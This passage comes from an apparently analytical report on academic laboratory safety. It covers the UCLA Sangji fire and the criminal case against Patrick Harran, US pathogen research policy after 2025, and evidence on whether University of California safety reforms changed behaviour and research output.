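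Different inspection schedules make the comparison with biosafety harder to interpret. A laboratory that expects an inspector once every three years, just as its approval comes up for renewal, has time and a strong reason to tidy up. Its researchers' behaviour between inspections is unknown. But a three-year gap gives problems time to build up, so the difference in schedules could raise or lower the rate.

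The checklist may also put chemistry laboratories at a disadvantage. A common reason for a 30-day return was that a laboratory did not have a satisfactory SOP for each of its hazardous chemicals. Some groups threw chemicals away to avoid writing SOPs for them. A laboratory that uses two radioactive materials has far less to document than one with hundreds of reagents. UCLA had rewritten its general safety rules after Sangji's death, so researchers were still getting used to them in 2010, whereas the radiation rules were decades old. The fall from 38% to 27% in two years suggests that part of the gap was temporary.

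Gibson also ran the office whose inspections he was describing, and the paper does not include the biosafety data. The figures are fairly good evidence that UCLA's laboratories followed radiation rules better than general safety rules, and weak evidence that they followed biosafety rules better than general ones. The figures do not measure how people work when no inspector is there.

### Does biosafety training neglect motivation?

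Some specialists criticise biosafety training for teaching people how to decontaminate a surface or put on a respirator but doing little to persuade them that these precautions matter when nobody is watching. Rules can't cover every situation, particularly in new research, so safety partly depends on scientists who look for risks without being told to. When organisers of a US conference surveyed safety staff and scientists, both groups named competing priorities most often as the obstacle to safer laboratories, followed by apathy. The specialists think biosafety offices should use research on persuasion and social norms. For example, safety staff might visit a research group and ask its members to explain the risks of their field, making clear that the visit is not an audit.

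The H5N1 incident fits this argument well. The scientist was experienced and knew the recommended practice, but apparently cut it short to get to a meeting, so more training in technique would not have helped.

Apathy does not explain the other incidents well. The researcher at Texas A&M was, by many accounts, highly competent and reliable. She followed the right precautions for tuberculosis but needed someone to tell her how Brucella differed. The CDC scientist who prepared the anthrax took the trouble to test the samples before moving them, but did not know that the test was inadequate. Both needed more technical training, or a reviewer who knew more than they did. A course for laboratory staff would also not have reached the officials at Texas A&M who hid the infection.

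A more basic objection is that hardly anyone has tested motivational training in biosafety, and its advocates can cite no rigorous trial. Studies of other workplaces do suggest that norms can change behaviour. The conference survey is also limited, because people who report competing priorities may be describing their incentives rather than their attitudes, and a more inspiring course would not give them more time.

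### US policy since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. NIH soon began ending or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" projects, broadly defined as experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, with serious consequences for society. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices recording these actions.

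The permanent policy came on 28 July 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it bans federal funding for such work in the United States and abroad. It replaces a system based on a limited list of pathogens with one based on what an experiment might lead to. For borderline projects, the principal investigator and an institutional review body must weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. The project can then go to further review, and a single independent board will serve all federal agencies. Both the institution and the investigator must attest that proposed research is not of the banned kind.

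The government set deadlines of 26 October for setting up the board and 25 November for publishing detailed guidance. Projects that NIH paused in 2025 as possibly dangerous stay suspended until agencies finish that guidance. Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would confuse people about what the government will fund. Clear wording matters more under the new approach because researchers have to judge consequences, which is harder than checking a list of pathogens.

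NIH is separately replacing its Guidelines. NIH (2025) announced the review in September 2025, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft in August 2026. The draft would cover unmodified human pathogens as well as altered organisms, closing the largest gap in the current rules. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even for projects NIH doesn't fund. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final version in the autumn. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the old Guidelines still apply.

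Two of the proposed changes concern the reporting of incidents like those above. Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor incidents that they need not send to NIH. Outsiders could then read the kind of reports that the Sunshine Project had to request, but institutions worried about publicity would have another reason to leave incidents out. NIH also wants a national centre to collect and analyse anonymised reports of accidents and near misses. If laboratories cooperate, the centre could eventually produce some of the missing data on infections.

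### Approval, money or fear?

Biologists probably do follow their formal rules modestly better than chemists follow theirs. The hazard itself doesn't seem to explain the difference. Anthrax frightens people more than a bottle of solvent does, but microbes and radiation are invisible, while chemists work with flames, fumes and broken glass. If people were most careful around dangers they could see, UCLA's general laboratories should have done best and its radiation laboratories worst, but that didn't happen. Public fear may have helped to produce strict rules for pathogens and radiation without necessarily making the people who work with them more careful.

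The threat of losing funding gives the NIH Guidelines their force, and it is a good way to make a university set up a committee. But it can't fully explain why some safety rules are followed better than others, because radiation had the best figures at UCLA and its rules are enforced through government licensing, whoever funds the research. The threat also gives institutions a motive to hide accidents.

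Prior approval is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Work with radiation and the riskier kinds of biology requires it, and most chemistry does not. CDC's investigators blamed the anthrax incident mainly on the lack of a reviewed plan, although the laboratory also supervised the scientist too loosely and had no written procedure for confirming that such samples were dead. Requiring approval is not enough by itself, since Texas A&M ran experiments that CDC had never approved. It seems to work when someone also checks that the experiment matches what was approved and can stop it if it doesn't. This conclusion rests on one university's inspections and four incidents, and the UCLA figures cannot separate the effect of approval from that of older and simpler rules.

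Approval also takes time, which is a serious objection to requiring it for every chemical reaction. NIH's own draft would let a single committee member approve several classes of lower-risk experiment that now need the full committee's approval.

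## What happens when principal investigators are held personally responsible?

Unlike prior approval, prosecution can come only after an accident, but the prospect of a trial may make other PIs more careful. The main American test of this idea is the UCLA case. A University of California safety presentation describes it as the first in which a professor and a university both faced criminal proceedings.

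### From a fine to felony charges

In May 2009 Cal/OSHA cited UCLA for four violations, classing three as serious and none as wilful. It fined the university, rather than Harran, $31,875. UCLA had given Harran $3.2 million to set up his laboratory, about a hundred times the fine.

The criminal investigation went further, and in December 2009 Baudendistel recommended charging both Harran and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter and felony violations of the labour code, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2012). The district attorney filed charges two years later, on 27 December 2011, but left out manslaughter. The charges accused Harran and the Regents, the university's governing board, of wilfully violating safety standards. The alleged failures were largely the ones Cal/OSHA had cited in 2009. Each faced three counts at first, and Harran later faced four. Claims Journal reported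 that he risked up to four and a half years in prison and the Regents risked a fine of up to $4.5 million. UCLA's head of legal affairs called the death "a tragedy but not a crime" in the Daily Bruin's *DA reaches settlement with UC Regents in UCLA lab fire case* (2012).

California law made it easier to charge a professor than federal law did. If a wilful violation causes a death or lasting injury, *Section 6425* of the California Labor Code (2011) applies to employers and to any employee who directs or manages others. The federal equivalent covers only employers, according to Einolf's (2013) summary for a chemical safety mailing list in *Judge denies three Harran defense motions*. In the same discussion, the safety director at the University of California, Riverside, predicted "a large brain drain out of California" if a conviction survived appeal.

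### What "wilful" meant

For civil penalties, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Classification of Violations and Definitions* defines a violation as wilful if the employer either knowingly broke a safety law or knew about a hazardous condition and "made no reasonable effort to eliminate" it.

In *Rick's Electric, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Appeals Bd* (2000), the California Court of Appeal upheld a finding of wilful violation against an electrical firm, which raised the penalty from $4,000 to $40,000. A foreman had sent an apprentice to strip cables that the foreman sincerely believed were dead, and a 277-volt shock stopped the apprentice's heart. The firm had had a similar accident about three weeks earlier, after which an inspector had explained the rules, including that every cable must be treated as live until somebody tested it. The regulator had to prove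 knowledge, which it need not do for a merely serious violation, but it did not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm.

That ruling concerned a civil penalty. The criminal statute uses the Penal Code's definition of "willfully", which implies an intentional act, according to LegalFina's *Section § 6423*. Prosecutors would also have had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a regulator only has to show that a wilful violation is more likely than not.

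The evidence of what Harran knew was substantial but disputed. An inspector had recorded the missing lab coats two months before the fire. Harran told Baudendistel that Hurley, the postdoc who may have given Sangji some guidance, often went without a coat. But he said the people he saw without coats were not doing anything dangerous at the time, and that he had never seen Sangji work in the hood without one.

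University officials objected that Cal/OSHA's first inquiry had found no wilful violations. This argument is weak because Baudendistel was still interviewing witnesses in September 2009, four months after the citations, and had evidence that the first inquiry lacked, although no jury ever decided whether that evidence was enough.

### How the cases ended

In a settlement on 27 July 2012, the Regents accepted responsibility for the conditions in Harran's laboratory, endowed a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name and agreed to a safety programme for chemistry and biochemistry departments on every campus. According to a news report reproduced by the blog Chemjobber (2012), much of the programme required the university to follow laws it was already accused of breaking. The University of California (2013) told its staff that the agreement went beyond existing rules on written procedures and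 on reporting serious injuries. It also explained that a conviction could have led to the loss of funding and licences across the whole university, not just at UCLA.

Harran was not a party to that settlement. His lawyers argued that he believed a previous employer and a senior member of his group had trained Sangji adequately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA chemistry professor ordered to stand trial in fatal lab fire* (2013). The previous employer had already told Baudendistel that Sangji never handled chemicals that ignite in air there. In April 2013 a judge ordered Harran to stand trial.

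Harran's lawyers then argued that the charges applied only to employers, and Sangji's employer was the university. A second judge, George Lomeli, rejected this argument in August because Harran had the authority to recruit, interview and hire staff (Chemjobber, 2013, *Well, that was quick*). Most PIs have the same authority, so the reasoning could apply to them too, although a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

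On 20 June 2014 Harran and the prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case and ends it if the defendant meets certain conditions. He did not have to plead guilty. UCLA listed the main terms:

- 800 hours of community service in its hospital system
- a summer course in organic chemistry, taught every year for five years, for students from poorer parts of Los Angeles
- talks on laboratory safety to new UCLA students
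- no further material safety violations in his laboratory for five years

He also paid $10,000 to the burn centre that had treated Sangji. The prosecutor called the agreement the "best resolution possible", according to Century City-Westwood News, but Sangji's brother and sister objected to it.

Harran also lost a professional honour the following year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, named him one of 347 new fellows. Chemjobber (2015) recorded in *Prof. Patrick Harran selected as AAAS fellow* that when critics protested, the society's press office replied that selection depended strictly on scientific achievement. Members of the reviewing committee then learned of Sangji's death, and on 18 December 2015 the society's council approved a new review. The Scientist reported that AAAS withdrew the honour, explaining that the first review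 "had not included all relevant information".

Lomeli dismissed the criminal charges on 6 September 2018, nine months early and over the district attorney's objection, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. Harran's lawyer had asked for the early dismissal at a routine hearing. By then, almost ten years after the fire, no court had convicted anyone. Sangji's family had planned to speak at the final hearing in 2019, and her sister told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that nobody had warned them it might not take place.

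### Who bears the penalties

| Penalty | Who bore it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety fine, UCLA | University | $31,875 |
| Workplace safety fines, Hawaii | University | Up to $115,500 |
| Ban on select-agent research, and payment, Texas A&M | University | More than seven months, and $1 million |
| Criminal settlement, University of California | Regents | $500,000 scholarship and a new safety programme |
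| Deferred prosecution, UCLA | Harran | $10,000, community service and teaching |
| Withdrawal of AAAS fellowship | Harran | Loss of an honour |

Universities paid nearly all the money and can also shield a PI from the cost of a prosecution. UCLA's legal defence cost $4.5 million, 450 times what Harran paid to the burn centre. Chemistry World's *Society reverses nomination of UCLA’s Harran as fellow* credits that defence with enabling him to settle out of court.

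Criminal cases are rare in California workplaces of every kind. Cal/OSHA's investigators closed 205 cases in 2024 and referred eight to prosecutors, according to the agency's *Bureau of Investigations (BOI) Report 2024*. They closed 170 of the 205 because the agency had issued no serious citation related to the accident. Staff shortages may have reduced the number of citations. The California State Auditor found that 32% of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant in the 2023–24 fiscal year, and that some fines were lower than the violations may have warranted.

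A bill in California's 2025–26 legislative session, AB 2321, would involve prosecutors sooner. As first proposed, it would have Cal/OSHA promptly notify the local district attorney of deaths and permanent total disabilities, according to the National Law Review. A version analysed by the California Legislature applies only to Alameda and Santa Clara counties, which include the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford, but not UCLA.

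### Does the threat make PIs more careful?

Safety officers at UCLA and UC Davis told Galasso and colleagues that many PIs were "terrified" after the fire. Some PIs said at the time that it could have happened in their own laboratory. This testimony is second-hand, but it suggests that PIs began to see accidents as a personal risk. In 2009, long before anyone charged Harran, they were already speculating that he might go to prison.

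In the economists' model, fear of this kind has an advantage over a uniform safety rule. When PIs stand to lose more from each accident, δ, their perceived loss from accidents, rises most for those with the most dangerous laboratories. A minimum standard requires the least change from those PIs, because they are already making more effort. The table uses the earlier illustrative value of 0.3 for ρ, the extent to which safety makes research harder.

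| | Less dangerous laboratory | More dangerous laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost of accidents (δ) at first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Safety effort at first | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Effort if the PI's loss rises by half | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Effort under a minimum standard of 0.5 instead | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This advantage disappears if PIs misjudge the danger. The PI in Hawaii would still not have known what was wrong with the large tank if the penalty had been heavier.

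Prosecution is also unlikely. In the earlier illustration, a careless group had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident each year, twice that of a careful group. If one serious accident in 20 led to charges, the careless PI would face a 1 in 2,000 chance of prosecution each year, and becoming careful would reduce it to 1 in 4,000. A PI who worked this out might not change much. The fear that safety officers described probably came from how vivid Sangji's death and Harran's position were, and it could fade if no similar case follows.

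Chemists disagreed about the effect of the agreement with Harran. Paul Bracher of Saint Louis University thought it would slightly harm safety by showing that the government was not serious about enforcing labour law in universities. Russ Phifer, who ran a registry of certified chemists, thought the charges had already improved safety and that the case had done more for it than anything else in 20 years. Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* quotes both, but neither offered data.

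UCLA's later record can't show whether PIs' fear or stricter oversight changed behaviour, because the university tightened its rules and inspections immediately after the fire, when PIs were most afraid. The two causes are easier to separate at UC Davis, where the large increase in training and inspections came only after the 2012 settlement, more than three years after the fire. But even at UC Davis, safety staff began pressing chemists about how they stored hazardous materials immediately after the fire.

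One of Baudendistel's observations suggests that an accident and a fine were not enough to change behaviour. In September 2009 he interviewed the graduate student whose shirt had caught fire in 2007, and found him working at a bench without a lab coat. The student had spent about a week in a burn centre, and Sangji had died eight months before the interview. He said most of his group's work was not chemically hazardous, which may explain the missing coat, but he also used acids, carcinogens and open flames.

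### One person or the institution?

Blaming a PI can distract from failures higher up. Ménard and Trant note that UCLA had put Harran in temporary rooms that were 30–40% smaller than he needed and had no stockroom. It let him supervise staff without checking whether he could meet its safety requirements. Before his appointment, he signed many required papers, including a form acknowledging a handbook that he could not remember seeing. The former manager of chemical safety, William Peck, told Baudendistel that "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did", because the EHS office didn't either.

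These failures are a good reason to hold the university responsible as well, but they do not excuse the PI. UCLA's own policy made PIs responsible for safety in the work they controlled, and nobody else was in a position to ask Sangji whether she knew how to handle tert-butyllithium. Prosecutors charged both Harran and the university. The university's settlement also changed the rules for laboratories that had not had an accident, which punishing Harran alone could not have done.

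### Does punishment discourage reporting?

A PI who fears punishment can try to prevent accidents or try to hide them. Ménard and Trant argue that blaming victims has led people to see investigations as punishment, and that this increases under-reporting. The argument is plausible, particularly given that Texas A&M officials kept quiet about an infection, but Ménard and Trant give no figures for reporting before and after a punishment.

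The UCLA case does not show whether the threat of prosecution makes researchers less willing to report accidents. The university had failed to tell Cal/OSHA about two earlier injuries, at a time when no American professor seems to have faced charges over a laboratory accident, so accidents evidently went unreported even without fear of prosecution. After 2012 the settlement added duties to report serious injuries, so a later rise in reports would be weak evidence that researchers had become more willing to speak up.

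Because a wilful violation requires knowledge, a PI who avoids looking for hazards is harder to punish than one who finds a hazard and is slow to fix it. The electrical case limits this defence, since the firm could not plead ignorance once it knew the rule. Under Harran's agreement, another material violation could have revived the charges, which gave him a strong reason to run a safe laboratory but also a reason to hide any violation.

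Career penalties could have the same flaw. Neal Langerman, a former chair of the American Chemical Society's safety division, proposed that universities consider accident reports, investigations and compliance with safety policy when they decide on promotion, tenure and departmental resources. He also wanted funders and prize committees to turn down PIs with poor safety records. Counting accident reports against a PI would penalise groups that report honestly. Inspection results are a better measure because they depend less on what the group chooses to disclose. Penalising PIs for failing to correct known hazards is better still, since they can avoid the penalty by fixing the problem.

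Ménard and Trant found in 2020 that nobody had put these proposals into practice. They also said they knew of no PI who had lost a post or funding over safety, though they did not base this on a search of disciplinary records, which universities rarely publish. Harran's career is consistent with their statement. He held an endowed chair at UCLA when the fire happened, still held it when AAAS withdrew his fellowship, and was still a professor there when the judge dismissed the charges.

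## Did the University of California's reforms change behaviour, and what did they cost?

In the month after the fire, a team of safety specialists and fire marshals inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in UCLA's chemistry department. Gibson and colleagues recount that nobody could tell the inspectors how many laboratories, PIs or researchers the whole campus had, or how many hazardous chemicals it stored. In eleven laboratories, cabinets for chemicals that react with water had stood directly under the emergency showers for over a decade.

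### What UCLA changed

UCLA first built an online register, the Laboratory Hazard Assessment Tool, from a University of Iowa paper questionnaire. At least once a year, each PI must record the group's members, rooms and types of hazard. The EHS office uses the entries to assign each laboratory one of four hazard levels. Twice a year, it inspects those in the highest level, such as groups using chemicals that ignite in air. By 2012, 88% of PIs across the campus had complied, including all those in chemistry. The register still missed many people, listing 4,326 researchers that year when 7,356 took the compulsory safety course.

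The office also rewrote its inspection checklist after comparing those of 16 universities. The new one has 91 points, and the response depends on what the inspector finds:

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Handling a hazardous substance without the right PPE | Correct it on the spot or stop the work |
| Serious | Flammable chemicals in the wrong place | Re-inspection after 48 hours |
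| Less serious | A missing SOP or training record | Re-inspection every 30 days until the group fixes it |

If a PI ignores an inspector's report, the EHS director now takes the problem to the department chair and dean, and then to two vice chancellors. The university can close a laboratory if a severe problem goes uncorrected for 48 hours.

Many researchers resisted at first, partly because the inspectors knew little about their experiments. When inspectors left, the office replaced them with people who had done research, several of whom had doctorates in chemistry or other sciences. It could hire during a recession because UCLA exempted it from a hiring freeze. Inspectors now had to send most reports by the next working day. Each month a senior officer repeated one inspection by each inspector to check that the results matched.

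Training expanded even faster than inspection. Everyone who works in a laboratory, including visitors and volunteers, must take a basic course in person and then a refresher each year. PIs take their own class on their legal duties, and by mid-2013 every active PI had done so. Completed classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012. These totals count a person once for each class, and in 2012 there were about three completed classes for each person who took the basic course. The online classes end in short tests that let people correct their wrong answers. Completing one shows that a researcher went through the material, but not that they can handle tert-butyllithium safely.

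UCLA adopted its own PPE policy in 2010, according to the Daily Bruin (2014). Other campuses followed more slowly. After the 2012 settlement, the University of California created a laboratory safety manager position to help all ten campuses meet its terms, the Daily Bruin (2012) reported. A university-wide PPE policy took effect in March 2014, and the university paid for the first round of equipment. UC Santa Cruz (2015) put the total at over 94,000 lab coats, 135,000 pairs of protective eyewear and 10,000 face shields.

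Many of the coats were flame-resistant. UC Davis' *ThermoMan takes the heat to show importance of proper lab coats* describes a test on a dummy fitted with heat sensors. The sensors registered burns over 58% of the dummy's body in an ordinary coat of polyester and cotton, and 13% in the university's flame-resistant coat. A dummy is a poor stand-in for someone with burning liquid on her hands and clothes, but the result suggests that a rule requiring any lab coat would have protected researchers much less than one specifying flame-resistant coats.

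The university also went beyond the federal Laboratory Standard, whose main requirements do not cover fire and explosion. In the slides *Laboratory Safety at UC* (Smith, 2019), the university's head of environment, health and safety says that its chemical safety programme covers physical hazards as well as toxic ones.

### What inspectors found

The best evidence on behaviour comes from the unannounced visits, which UCLA began in autumn 2010. Inspectors arrived without warning and looked for a few things they could check quickly, such as coats, eye protection, gloves, long trousers and closed shoes. They also noted food and drink. Gibson and colleagues give the number of visits and deficiencies, from which the rates follow:

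| | Late 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 255 | 221 | 898 |
| Deficiencies | 124 | 52 | 67 |
| Deficiencies per 100 visits | 49 | 24 | 7 |
| Lab-coat violations per 100 visits | 7 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Food or drink violations per 100 visits | 8–9 | 8–9 | About 2 |

The totals probably include food and drink, in which case the other deficiencies fell from about 40 per 100 visits to about 5. Glove violations fell tenfold. Gibson and colleagues suggest that this was an easy case because gloves also keep skin bacteria out of the experiment. Researchers were worst at following the rules on shoes and lab coats.

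Results from scheduled inspections improved less. The share of laboratories that needed a return visit after 48 hours fell from 38% in 2010 to 29% in 2011, and then only to 27% in 2012. The share that needed a 30-day visit, often because of problems with standard operating procedures, stayed at about 85–95%. In 2012, laboratories corrected over 97% of serious problems within three days and about 90% of lesser ones within the year.

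Researchers at UCLA seem to have started wearing lab coats well before they finished their paperwork, although people often suspect that compliance programmes produce paperwork without changing behaviour. But wearing a coat is about the easiest precaution to adopt, and storing flammable chemicals properly takes more thought. Four years into the reforms, inspectors were still finding a serious problem of some kind in more than a quarter of laboratories.

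### Could something else explain the improvement?

The fall in deficiencies is much too large to be due to chance, but it could be misleading if inspectors visited different kinds of laboratory in different years. Gibson and colleagues do not explain how the office chose the 255 groups it visited in 2010. If it started with the most hazardous laboratories, where PPE matters most, later visits to less hazardous ones would have lowered the deficiency rate even if nobody had changed their habits.

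By a rough calculation, the choice of laboratories explains at most about five-sixths of the fall, provided that inspectors reached every group at least once in 2012. UCLA had 712 active PIs that year. Suppose that the 255 groups visited in 2010 had all the deficiencies on campus, that the other 457 had none, and that nobody's behaviour changed. One visit to each group in 2012 would then have found 124 deficiencies in 712 visits, or 17 per 100. Inspectors made 898 visits, and if all the extra ones went to laboratories without deficiencies, the rate would be 14 per 100. The actual rate was 7. These assumptions are extreme, and with a more realistic mix of laboratories, the choice would explain far less of the fall.

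By 2012 inspectors were making three or four unannounced visits every working day, and word may have spread along a corridor once they reached the first lab. Some researchers probably put on a lab coat because they expected an inspector. UCLA could still count that as a success as long as the visits continued, but it does not mean researchers cared more about wearing coats. The figures stop in 2012, so they do not show whether the habit lasted.

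UCLA's results also weren't compared with those of another university. Sangji's death was widely known among chemists, and some might have become more careful without any new rules. Prosecutors charged Harran in the last week of 2011, too late to explain the halving between 2010 and 2011, though the charges may have contributed to the further drop in 2012.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem, and it probably makes the reforms look less effective than they were. UCLA had been training and inspecting its researchers for more than a year and a half before the first unannounced visit. Lab-coat violations then stood at 7 per 100 visits. Baudendistel had found that before the fire, people in virtually all of the university's laboratories routinely worked without coats, so most of the change may have come before anyone started counting.

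There is partial evidence about those uncounted months. In August 2009 Cal/OSHA reviewed laboratory safety at UCLA and concluded that the university still had not provided adequate training and protective clothing. It fined UCLA a further $67,720 (Reynolds, 2010, *UCLA fined for failing to report 2007 lab fire to Cal/OSHA*). UCLA contested the citations, pointing out that it had already revamped its training and issued coats. If the regulator was right, much of the improvement came between that review and the autumn of 2010. The comparison is loose, though, because Baudendistel was describing a general habit, while the 7% comes from violations seen during a brief visit, when people may not have been doing anything that required a coat.

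All three authors had a stake in the programme's success. Gibson ran the EHS office, Imke Schröder was at the UC Center for Laboratory Safety, and Nancy Wayne was the associate vice chancellor who chaired the Center's advisory board. The Center paid for the study, and Schröder still leads the Center, according to the university president's office's *CoE Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2026). These ties don't make the counts wrong, and people trying to flatter the programme would probably not have drawn attention to the 85–95% of laboratories that failed some part of a scheduled inspection. Independent observers might still have recorded more violations.

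### Did accidents become rarer?

Gibson and colleagues say that nobody had yet established whether the changes affected UCLA's accident rate. They also cite manufacturing research that found no significant link between safety scores and the number of accidents.

Later figures don't fill the gap. In 2020 UCLA reported its safety record to a sustainability rating scheme run by the Association for the Advancement of Sustainability in Higher Education (AASHE). AASHE's *PA-15* (2020) shows zero work-related injuries among the equivalent of 37,176 full-time employees, and a full score of two points. The zero is not reliable, because UCLA wrote further down the form that it was exempt from reporting total injuries and so did not track them in this way.

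Other sources count injuries, but not specifically those in laboratories. UC San Diego's *Work-Related Injury and Illness Statistics* links to five years of summaries covering the general campus, its oceanography institution and support areas. The Daily Nexus, the student newspaper at UC Santa Barbara, counted 115 workplace safety cases and 142 violations across the University of California from 2016 to 2026. Those cases involve every kind of workplace, and six of the 14 incidents in 2020 were related to COVID-19. The count also leaves out people who were not employees. When a UCLA student was burned in a chemistry laboratory in 2019, the regulator decided it had no jurisdiction.

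Accidents continued after the reforms. Fortier (2019), in *Chemical explosion occurs in lab in Molecular Sciences Building*, reported that an explosion at UCLA in April 2019 left one student with minor injuries. Ménard and Trant mention another UCLA explosion earlier that year, which briefly put someone in hospital. A campus with thousands of laboratory workers would probably have some accidents even if the reforms had halved the risk. Smith's slides describe a graduate student who had an accident while wearing goggles, gloves and a flame-resistant coat and was not hurt. Cases like this are a reason to think that wearing PPE more often makes injuries less severe, but they cannot replace a count of injuries.

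### What the equipment cost

Protective equipment is the only part of the reforms whose cost is even roughly known. Each person at UC Irvine received about $300 worth, according to New University's *New Personal Protective Equipment Distributed to Lab Personnel* (2014). About 3,700 people had registered for UCLA's distribution shortly before it took place. If each of them also received $300 worth, the equipment would have cost about $1.1 million.

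A flame-resistant coat cost the university about $112 and could last five years. UC Davis planned to hand out 5,718 of them for about $640,000, or roughly $130,000 a year if they lasted that long. Flame-resistant coats made up two-fifths of the coats at Davis. If the share was the same at every campus, the flame-resistant coats in the first round would have cost the whole university a little over $4 million.

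Smith puts the university's payments in the Sangji case at more than $9 million. The coats were cheap by comparison, although they alone would not have prevented the case. The larger costs of the reforms are harder to estimate. They include inspectors' salaries, software, and the time researchers spent in classes and writing SOPs. Galasso and colleagues report that the university eventually required SOPs for about 1,000 chemicals, and that groups at first had to fill out a paper form for each one.

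### Did researchers publish less?

If the new duties took a lot of time away from experiments, publications should have fallen. Galasso and colleagues checked whether they did at 592 University of California chemistry laboratories between 2004 and 2017, excluding Harran's.

Galasso and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They needed a comparison group because chemists everywhere were publishing more, so a rise in publications after the fire could not be credited to the reforms. Chemistry doctoral students sorted the laboratories into 512 "wet" ones, which do experiments with chemicals or biological materials, and 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computing. The safety rules hardly affected the dry laboratories, so the change in their publications can be used to estimate what would have happened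 in the wet ones without the reforms.

Dry laboratories averaged 9.19 papers a year after 2008. Wet laboratories had been publishing 0.30 fewer than dry ones before the fire, so without the reforms they should have averaged about 8.89. The study estimates the effect of the reforms with an equation of this form:

papers = β × (wet laboratory, after 2008) + laboratory effect + year effect + controls + error

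The laboratory effect accounts for lasting differences in productivity between groups, and the year effect accounts for good and bad years that all groups share. The model also controls for the PI's time at the university and the laboratory's publications over the previous three years. β is the extra change in wet laboratories after these adjustments.

The estimated effect, β, was −0.28 papers a year, a fall of about 3%. The standard error was 0.49, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.24 to +0.68 papers, or from a 14% loss to an 8% gain relative to expected output. Galasso and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the claim that safety significantly reduces productivity. That is fair, but the results don't rule out a substantial loss either. The lower end of the interval is close to the fall of about 15% found in a study they cite of laboratories that unexpectedly lost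 equipment.

For UCLA alone, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable drop in publications. The standard error was more than one paper a year, so the confidence interval extends about two papers in either direction, compared with an average of fewer than eight papers per UCLA laboratory.

Several features of the study could hide a real loss:

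- **Late reforms elsewhere.** The study treats every year from 2009 as affected, but UC Davis greatly increased training and inspections only after July 2012. If the new rules cut output by 10% from 2013, averaging over all nine years would show a loss of under 6%.
- **The control for past publications.** A laboratory that publishes less in 2010 because of the rules enters 2011 with a weaker record. The equation then expects less of it, so part of the loss looks normal.
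- **The choice of laboratories.** The sample includes only groups that published regularly in leading journals, judged partly on years after the fire. A group that the rules had crippled might have dropped out of the sample altogether.
- **Funding.** Extra money for experimental chemistry could have made up for lost time. Galasso and colleagues had no funding data for individual laboratories, but they found no relative growth in the size of wet ones, and national surveys showed research funding rising faster in computer science than in chemistry.

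At least one bias could instead overstate the loss. If computational chemistry was booming for unrelated reasons, wet laboratories would seem to have fallen behind even if the rules had no effect on their output. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2009, which makes this somewhat less likely. Galasso and colleagues also tried other statistical models, and most of those showed small losses too, none of them distinguishable from zero. The yearly estimates for wet laboratories dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered. The dip could be noise, or it could reflect the time people needed to get used to the rules while the safety offices simplified their forms.

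At universities outside the University of California, where the sample was much larger, the study found an effect very close to zero. Galasso and colleagues take this as a sign that their main result holds more widely. This support is weak, because the effect would also be close to zero if those universities had changed their rules only a little.

### Did chemists avoid dangerous materials?

Galasso and colleagues also checked whether the chemicals mentioned in UCLA's papers carry the word "danger" under the international labelling system. Wet laboratories as a whole mentioned such chemicals no less often after the fire than dry ones did. Mentions are a crude measure of handling, because a chemist can simulate methylamine on a computer without handling it. Dry laboratories published 2.65 papers a year that mentioned dangerous compounds, not far below the 3.30 from wet laboratories.

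A change appeared only in the laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most. Of 42 wet laboratories whose PIs stayed at UCLA throughout, Galasso and colleagues identified the eight whose earlier papers had most often involved such chemicals. Compared with the other 34, these eight published about 1.2 fewer papers a year that mentioned dangerous chemicals, and most of the drop involved flammable ones. They also became less likely to use dangerous compounds that nobody at UCLA had used before, by about 40% of the average rate, but no less likely to try unfamiliar safe ones.

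Eight laboratories is a very small sample. The paper's text and table give different significance levels for the two main results, and judging by the standard errors, both appear to only just pass the usual 5% test. Regression to the mean is another concern, because groups chosen for using unusually many dangerous chemicals in one period will tend to use fewer in the next, even if nothing else changes.

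The reforms explain the pattern better than regression to the mean does. The drop was concentrated in flammable chemicals, the kind that killed Sangji, with no clear drop for acutely toxic ones. It was largest in 2013 and 2014, just after the settlement, and then faded. A drop caused by regression to the mean would more likely have appeared at once and lasted. Most likely, a few of the groups with most reason to worry became more cautious for some years.

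Whether that is good or bad depends on the experiment. Safety specialists recommend replacing a flammable solvent with a safer one, but giving up on an unfamiliar compound could mean missing a discovery. Galasso and colleagues compared the wording of abstracts and found no general change in what these eight groups studied. The groups' papers that relied most on dangerous chemicals did stay closer to their earlier work, but that result comes from a small number of papers.

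The new paperwork also led some UCLA researchers to throw out hazardous chemicals rather than write SOPs for them. Removing a hazard protects people better than wearing a lab coat. EHS officers told Galasso and colleagues that these were probably old or surplus stocks, so discarding them would have disrupted little research.

### Did the accident change academic chemistry?

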